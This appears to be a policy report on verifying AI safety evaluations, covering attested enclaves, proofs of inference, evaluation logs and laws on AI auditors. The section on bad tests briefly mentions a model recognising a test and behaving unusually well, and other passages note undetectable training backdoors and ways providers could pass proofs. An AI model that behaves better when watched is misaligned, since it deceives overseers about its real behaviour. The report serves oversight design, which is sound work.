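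Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in an enclave on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip (GPU) without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors without the enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. An enclave can attest that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike.

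A 2024 trial with the UK's AISI and Anthropic used only GPT-2, a very small model by then, and five rows of test data. GPUs with enclaves have since made larger tests practical. In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with reserved prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the extra computing, which they did not measure in the pilot. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing.

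The pilot was designed to keep the questions secret from Google and the weights secret from the evaluators, and it would be less convincing to a sceptical outsider. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it but agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system either, because building it required private signing keys. The paper describes no public log. The pilot also used only one GPU, whereas the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters next.

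### Signing a model

Model signing, in which a developer signs a hash of the weights, is the simplest part of the design. Anyone with the weights file can then check that it came from the developer and that nobody has altered it. This works well for published weights, but customers of a hosted model can't run the check because they don't have the file.

Ordinary attestation doesn't solve their problem because it measures the software at launch, before the weights load (Tinfoil, 2026). Tinfoil, a company that runs models in enclaves, has a system called Modelwrap that adds a public commitment to the weights, ties the server to that commitment and lets the customer's own software check that link.

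Signatures also need supporting institutions. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites Sigstore, a software signing system whose signatures became useful in practice only with known identities, agreed roots of trust and public records that people could monitor. Even then, a signature does not show the quality of what was signed. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a hash can identify a model but cannot establish that it is trustworthy, and even people who have the weights lack a generally effective way to detect a backdoor planted in training.

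### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. It is a file that lets anyone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs. In an evaluation, it could show that the model with a given logged hash gave a particular answer to a particular question, while keeping the weights private.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to combine such proofs into a verifiable test score. The method was far too slow for commercial models. One proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters (numerical weights) took 46 minutes, and each token of an answer needed its own proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that could handle a model with 13 billion parameters but needed 803 seconds for each pass through the model.

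Two systems from late 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a second system and compares it with FlashProve.

| System | Model | Speed of proving | Size of one proof | Hides the weights |
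|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | About 44 tokens per second | 134.8 MiB | No |

FlashProve's speed figure includes all the text the model processes, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows that text. Sable checks every token of a reply. For 4,096 tokens, it takes 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents.

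At that price, proving all 2,000 answers in the break-in test would cost $128 if each used 4,096 tokens, and would take one GPU about two days. An evaluator could afford that. Proving three million runs without a failure, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million, would cost about $192,000 and take one GPU nearly nine years.

The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one most developers serve. Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies with the hardware and how the work is divided. On a standard collection of text, Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and FlashProve's version of Maverick did so about 91% to 93% of the time. Unless the developer serves the whole-number version to its customers, the tested model will again differ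 from the served one.

Sable and FlashProve each have a further weakness. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Ten tests with 2,000 answers each would exceed that number, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but accepts a truncated answer as a valid shorter one. A developer could cut off an answer just before it became harmful and still have a valid proof for the part that was kept.

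Checking only a sample of the computation is faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few of them, whereas an older full proof for a model with seven billion parameters took 388 seconds. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses sampling, and can check a model in its normal arithmetic. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, which are most of what the developer's log entry would need. The first version does not cover separate models that filter the answers.

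Song's main target is a provider that saves money by serving a cheaper model. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be strict enough to catch a cheaper model, but a provider can turn harmful instructions into a refusal by changing only a few words. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation.

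These proofs do not cover what happens outside the model. In a test of an agent, the evaluator would also have to show that the simulated network behaved as described, for instance by running it in an enclave. Song explicitly excludes whether the information returned by external tools is true.

### Proposals for an evaluation log

A search in December 2026 found no public log of AI evaluations in use. The software for such a log would be easier to write than the rules for what it accepts. Laurie and colleagues note that CT's mechanism could record any kind of data, as long as the log has such rules. CT logs keep out junk by requiring each certificate to lead back to a CA on an approved list. An evaluation log might need a similar list of evaluators, but whoever kept the list could then exclude an evaluator for being critical.

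Several proposals cover parts of the design. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) would send attested results to a CT-style log, though for AI systems that grade grant applications. Outsiders could confirm that the approved model, marking scheme and instructions were loaded and that nobody changed the output afterwards. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers deposit commitments to their models, and to everything used to run them, with at least one independent governing body.

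The company GLACIS advertises signed receipts for safety tests. Its software hashes the prompts and answers on the customer's machines, independent witnesses sign the hashes, and a transparency log records them. Such a receipt could show that the customer did not rewrite a test record afterwards, but the customer would still choose which tests to record.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators state whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and how they deal with the risk of selective reporting. It also mentions publishing hashes of confidential test plans. An evaluator could fill in a card dishonestly, but a logged plan would at least make a missing result visible.

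### Bad tests and secret questions

A log can accurately record a worthless test. If all 500 requests were so crude that any model would refuse them, every hash would match and the model would pass. The same could happen if the model recognised the test and behaved unusually well. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally of gaps in the assumptions behind cryptographic certification of models.

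Publishing the requests would let outsiders judge them, but developers could then train their models on them. Revealing a few at random is a useful compromise. Suppose a dishonest evaluator knew that the model would give about 31 harmful answers and wanted to get the number down to 20 by replacing some requests with feeble ones. It would have to replace about 178 of the 500. If a public lottery, held after the plan was logged, then picked ten requests for the evaluator to reveal, the probability that none of them was feeble would be

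(322/500) × (321/499) × … × (313/491) ≈ 0.012.

The evaluator would then have only about a 1% chance of hiding all the weak requests, and an honest evaluator would have to write only ten new requests for the next test. The method works less well for subtler faults, such as requests that look difficult but the developer has already seen.

For tests about biological weapons, even ten requests and their answers might be too dangerous to publish. A second institute with the right clearance could inspect the plan, confirm that it matched the logged hash and sign a statement that the test was sensible. The public would still have to rely on trust, but in two organisations instead of one, which is an improvement if they are independent.

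### Chip makers and readers

Attested runs also depend on a few hardware manufacturers. If a manufacturer's signing keys leaked, an attacker could forge statements from every evaluator that used its chips, however carefully each had designed its tests. Song argues that attestation only moves the trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and the chips' resistance to physical snooping, and notes that the approach does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

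Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which statement to believe. This makes the result harder to forge, but it also makes the model and the questions easier to steal, because an attacker needs to break only one of the enclaves to get them. A developer would probably accept that risk for a small model sooner than for its most valuable one.

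Somebody also has to read the log. In the 1.1.1.1 case, nobody acted on the entries for months. Software could easily flag overdue reports and mismatched hashes in an evaluation log, but it takes an expert to judge whether a test was good. Domain owners read CT's logs to protect their own domain names, but the people a dangerous model might harm have no such name to search for, and most will never know that a report is missing.

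## Rules for auditors: who pays, who inspects, who can disqualify

A log can reveal that an evaluator changed a result, but not that the evaluator chose easy questions to please the developer. Pollution control, accounting and web security also depend on auditors who see things the public can't, and none of them relies only on auditors catching one another's mistakes. In India, researchers have tested changing who appoints and pays the auditor. US law requires inspectors to review accountants' files, and browser makers can reject an auditor's reports.

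### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, each heavily polluting factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, involving 473 factories.

About half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could no longer reward a favourable report or punish a critical one. A separate team repeated the measurements at a random sample of the sites. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

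Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less. Audit firms that worked under both systems also reported more accurately under the new one. They evidently already knew how to measure pollution, so a stricter licence would probably not have helped much.

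The plants got the main changes as a package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat checks mattered most. The repeat checks were probably essential. Without them, an auditor on a fixed fee would have no reason to make the plant look good, but could save money by not visiting it.

### Paying AI evaluators

Central payment would solve only part of the problem for AI evaluators, because even unpaid ones such as METR depend on developers for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay. Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Both states forbid payment that depends on the result, though California's ban applies only to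 auditors who seek a special designation.

Banning fees that depend on an audit's result still leaves evaluators with an incentive to write favourable reports, because they hope to be rehired. Suppose an annual audit pays an evaluator $1 million, and the developer rehires it 90% of the time after a favourable report but 50% of the time after a critical one. An evaluator that always writes favourable reports can expect 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 further audits, and one that always writes critical reports can expect 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Being critical therefore costs the evaluator about $8 million in expected fees.

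Random assignment would remove most of that incentive. It would also stop a developer from commissioning several evaluations and publishing only the most favorable. In the earlier example, a developer that could choose among five evaluators' reports had a 67% chance of getting a clean report on a dangerous model. If a lottery picked one of the five evaluators, and that evaluator had to publish its report, the chance would fall to 20%.

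A lottery, however, needs enough qualified auditors. Any competent auditor in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions, but few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If there are only two or three of them, each will expect to audit the same developer again soon. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors form consortia or subcontract where one organisation lacks the expertise. A lottery could then choose the lead organisation, which would hire the specialists.

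A levy on developers could pay for evaluations. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, makes large developers share the state's costs of administering the act. A regulator could collect a larger fee in the same way to cover evaluations.

Repeat checks are harder for AI than for factories because a model's answers are partly random. In the earlier example, somebody changed the reported number of harmful answers in a 2,000-answer test from 31 to 13. An inspector who repeated a fifth of the test would expect about six harmful answers at the true rate and between two and three at the reported rate. Raising an alarm at six or more would catch the false report about 59% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest evaluator about 5% of the time. Repeating the whole test and raising an alarm at 20 or more would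 catch the false report almost 99% of the time, with about the same risk of a wrong accusation. These figures assume that the answers are independent. The inspector would also need the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

### How the PCAOB inspects accountants

Companies listed on US stock markets choose and pay their own financial auditors, much as AI developers do. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, so did its auditor, Arthur Andersen. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, cites this as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which gives auditors a strong reason to be careful. But that threat had not stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. In 2002, Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight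 Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly those where they think mistakes are likely and a few at random. They review difficult areas, such as how the auditor checked the client's revenue, rather than redo the whole audit. They read the working papers and question the audit team. They record a serious deficiency if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be right, just as a model cleared by a careless evaluator may still be safe.

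In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest US firms together, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These rates overstate how common deficiencies are in audits generally, because inspectors favour audits where they expect problems. They are still high for a profession with exams, licences, detailed standards and two decades of inspections.

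Inspection seems to make auditors more careful. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the US, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because local governments would not allow it. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the random assignment in Gujarat.

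The PCAOB has failed to keep its own inspection plans confidential. Former PCAOB employees who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG, together with colleagues there, obtained lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which let KPMG staff go over those files beforehand. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. An inspector of AI evaluators would face the same danger, since an evaluator that obtained a list of planned checks would know where it could safely be careless.

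The PCAOB is also politically vulnerable. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator that supervises it, but the Senate dropped the provision. The PCAOB's 2026 budget was about 9% smaller than its 2025 budget.

### An auditor of auditors for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI, which it calls an "auditor of auditors". This non-profit could write standards and revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give the standards final approval so that they had public legitimacy, but the body would work outside government to keep up with the industry. The paper recommends that, until the body exists, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for published assessments of auditors and their work. Some of the paper's co-authors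 work for organisations that such a body would probably inspect, including METR and Apollo Research.

The paper also recommends an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialties, so an organisation might qualify to test hacking ability but not biological risk. Candidates could take an exam on models with planted flaws, although these may not resemble natural ones.

An inspector modeled on the PCAOB would spend most of its time reviewing files. For an AI evaluation, these would include the plan, prompts, transcripts, scoring decisions and the evaluator's correspondence with the developer about the final text. Singapore's and South Korea's institutes have shown that part of this is feasible by having people recheck a tenth of the transcripts an AI judge had scored. The correspondence may be just as useful to inspect, for example if an evaluator softened a conclusion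 after the developer complained.

The PCAOB's inspectors can compare an audit with settled accounting rules, but fewer rules exist for AI evaluators. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are still notoriously difficult to build. An inspector could find that an evaluator lost transcripts or misreported a score, but would have trouble proving that its questions were too easy. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and inspectors who punished only paperwork errors would encourage this.

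The inspector also needs oversight. In accounting, the SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget and rules, and the SEC answers to Congress. This chain of oversight does not guarantee good inspections, but unlike a proposal to add more watchers to CT, it ends with an institution that can replace the people responsible.

### Mozilla and WoSign's auditor

Monitors watch CAs, but browser makers also require each CA to pay for regular audits, and they decide whose audits to accept.

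In 2016, Mozilla investigated a series of failures at WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority (CA) that its Firefox browser trusted. WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a deadline for abandoning SHA-1, an old and weak hash function. It had also secretly bought another CA, StartCom. In 2015, it had issued a certificate covering github.com to someone who had only proved control of a subdomain.

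Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm had audited WoSign and passed it. In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject new certificates from both CAs and that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong. According to Mozilla's published record of the investigation, the auditors had missed several problems they should have found. The ban applied only to the Hong Kong firm, not to the rest of Ernst & Young's international network, so other CAs could still find an auditor easily.

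The CA/Browser Forum's current rules require a CA auditor to be independent of the CA, employ people skilled in examining certificate systems, and be bound by a law or professional code. The auditor also needs a licence or accreditation under one of two recognised schemes and at least $1 million of professional liability insurance, although a government's own audit agency is exempt from the insurance requirement. Mozilla requires a CA to get permission before using an auditor who does not meet these requirements.

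Most of these requirements concern the auditor's status. The auditors' work is confidential, but browser makers can judge an audit's quality partly from other evidence. For example, if a public log contains a badly made certificate that the CA issued during the audit period, they can ask why the auditor did not report it.

An AI evaluator's mistakes are less likely to be discovered this way, especially if they concern a model the developer uses only internally. A regulator would therefore have to do more of the checking itself.

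The power to disqualify could still lie with the people who rely on the reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and clarify whether insurance covers AI risks. A government department or an insurer could keep a list of evaluators whose reports it accepts, as Mozilla does for CA auditors. But disqualification is a credible threat only if another evaluator can take over. Accounting already has this problem with its four dominant firms, and it would be worse in AI if only one or two evaluators could test a particular risk.

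### Illinois requires an audit

In July 2026, Illinois followed California and New York in regulating large AI developers, but went further by making them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. The law applies to companies that develop the most capable models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year.

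Under the engrossed bill, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" and experience working with people who understand the safety of such models. It must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may impose precautions, such as making auditors read documents on its premises or restricting their notes.

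The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any serious deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself but must explain them as far as confidentiality allows.

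The bill requires each developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An auditor checks whether the framework covers the required subjects and whether the developer follows it, but does not test the model. A developer with a lenient framework could therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for AI safety.

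According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The engrossed bill's penalty section covers developers for violations including failing to have an audit and making false statements, but it sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a bad report. Illinois also has no register of auditors from which it could remove that auditor.

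### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations and AB 1405 as a state registry of auditors.

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an AI auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The signed text in *SB 813* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker GovBuddy, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge these companies reasonable market rates, but may not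 accept terms that tie payment to the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover an IVO that makes false statements in its reports, ignores appropriate standards, keeps poor records, has lapses in cybersecurity or behaves in a way that casts doubt on its competence. Each IVO will submit an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency could use these powers to inspect audits regularly, but the law does not require it to.

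Developers do not have to hire an IVO, because SB 813 explicitly does not make an audit a condition of developing or operating an AI system. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the court may consider an audit done under a standard that the law identifies, but the audit does not settle the case.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves one in which a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model, though a plaintiff could have tried to disprove this. The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Another version would have created a state commission to set safety standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the removal of the commission and state-made standards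 in August, but still called a California-specific system for IVOs premature.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. The latest text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of a model's hacking ability may therefore not count as a covered audit if no state law requires the controls being tested.

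To register under AB 1405, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claims about accuracy. The auditor does not have to pass an exam or show the agency a completed audit.

Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

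- They may not audit a company if they have a financial or business relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- They may not audit something they designed, built or operated for the company.
- They may not assign a person to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject while working for the company in the previous 12 months.
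- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in it.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, a member of the audit team could apply the day after finishing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, because an auditor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient even before applying.

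The audit report must describe what the auditor found, what it could not examine and how the company could fix any deficiencies. The auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could inspect them.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as satisfying its rules on reports and independence. When the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the state's accountancy board, which investigates under its own procedures. This avoids duplicate regulation, but a board that normally supervises accountants may have to decide whether someone tested an AI system properly.

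### Virginia orders a study

Virginia's HB 797 originally would have had organisations apply to a state agency for a licence to act as IVOs, according to *HB797* (2026) from VPAP, a Virginia non-profit that tracks state politics. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, urged legislators to reject what it called a broad, mandatory verification regime without clear evidence that it would improve public safety.

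The law that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), requires only a study. The commission must report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. If it recommends one, it must also consider whether licensing would work and which agency could run it. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the law works as intended, but the act doesn't require them to.

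### Status and quality

None of these laws sets up routine inspections of completed audits like the PCAOB's.

| Law | Must a developer have an audit? | What auditors must show | Check on the quality of an audit | Sanction for a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large, every year from 2028 | Independence and competence | None by the state, but the public sees a redacted report | None in the engrossed bill |
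| California SB 813 | No | Expertise and independence, if they want designation; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Annual report on methods; no set inspections | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registration from 1 January 2029 and independence | Investigation after a complaint | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | Nothing | None | None |

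AB 1405 comes closest to checking the quality of an individual audit, because it lets the agency investigate reported violations. But a lenient audit may well go unreported, because the company has no reason to object to a clean result and the public may never see the report. The auditor's employees are the most likely to report one, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to retaliate against them. Before removing an auditor from the registry, the agency must give it notice and a chance to correct or dispute the problem.

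The Gujarat experiment suggests that this is a serious gap. Audit firms there reported accurately when somebody repeated their measurements and the firms no longer depended on the plant for work. California would satisfy neither condition if its agency only kept a list and waited for complaints. The cheapest improvement would probably be for the agency to review a few randomly chosen audit files each year. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt any regulations reasonably necessary to carry out the law, but it mentions investigations only after a complaint, so routine inspections might require another law.

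California and Illinois each have rules the other lacks. Illinois requires audits, and the public will see part of each report. California can remove an auditor for misconduct. A state that combined these rules might still not know when to remove an auditor.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Auditors might then have to meet different rules in each state. This is a drawback, especially when there are so few evaluators, though SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable. OpenAI supported both California laws.

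CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could ignore the harms that matter most or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted the audit that the law requires some employers to publish. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide that it did not apply to their tools.

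### Embedded auditors and the Assure Act

California began planning stricter laws before its new ones had taken effect. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), a news report based on a release from the governor's office, describes a group of four advisers announced on 23 September. One proposal under consideration was to embed independent third parties in frontier AI companies to verify safety frameworks and assess the companies' own evaluations.

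The state's recommendations followed in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the Government Operations Agency consulted the four experts and the state's emergency services office. Under the recommendations, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors. The recommendations would make audits mandatory, whereas SB 813 left them voluntary, and would bring back state-made standards, which legislators had removed three months earlier.

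On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Californian legislator behind AB 1405, introduced the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are its co-sponsors. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would put outside auditors inside major developers and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. The legislature may change it as heavily as it changed SB 813.

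An embedded auditor could see much that an evaluator with ten days of access cannot, such as internal models, abandoned tests and staff arguments about whether to release a model. It could also notice when a developer changes a safeguard after an evaluation. In terms of the AI Assurance Levels, permanent access would help auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

Auditors who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see its problems as the company does. US accounting rules address a milder version of this risk by requiring the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. An embedded AI auditor might need to rotate much sooner, since AI changes a lot in five years. The auditor would also need an employer that does not depend on the developer for work. If the developer could choose the auditor and end the contract, the auditor would have better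 access than a Gujarat pollution auditor but much the same incentives.

### Federal and European rules

A national law could replace some of these state requirements. Illinois's engrossed bill lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal rules must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. In the statement that Xinhua reports, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Newsom also called for national rules.

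The proposals differ on who should do the checking. CDT's survey of ideas from industry, the states and the federal government includes private verification organisations, a single independent or semi-independent testing body, a government office that approves models before release, and auditors inside the companies. A single testing body could have more staff and better access than any evaluator has now. But no other evaluator could catch its mistakes, so having an inspector would matter even more.

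Under the European Union's AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI systems may assess the systems themselves, but some need an assessment by an outside "notified body". National authorities designate and monitor these bodies, and can suspend or withdraw a designation. For the most capable general-purpose models, the European Commission can carry out its own evaluations or appoint independent experts, whose access then does not depend on the developer's goodwill. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 asks developers of these models to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified one.

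The EU's rules on payment are closer to those in the US. Its Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms pay for an annual independent audit, but lets them choose the auditor. The act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits an audit organisation to ten consecutive years with the same platform. It also bars auditors from selling the platform related services for a year before and after the audit, which is stricter than California's rule on jobs.
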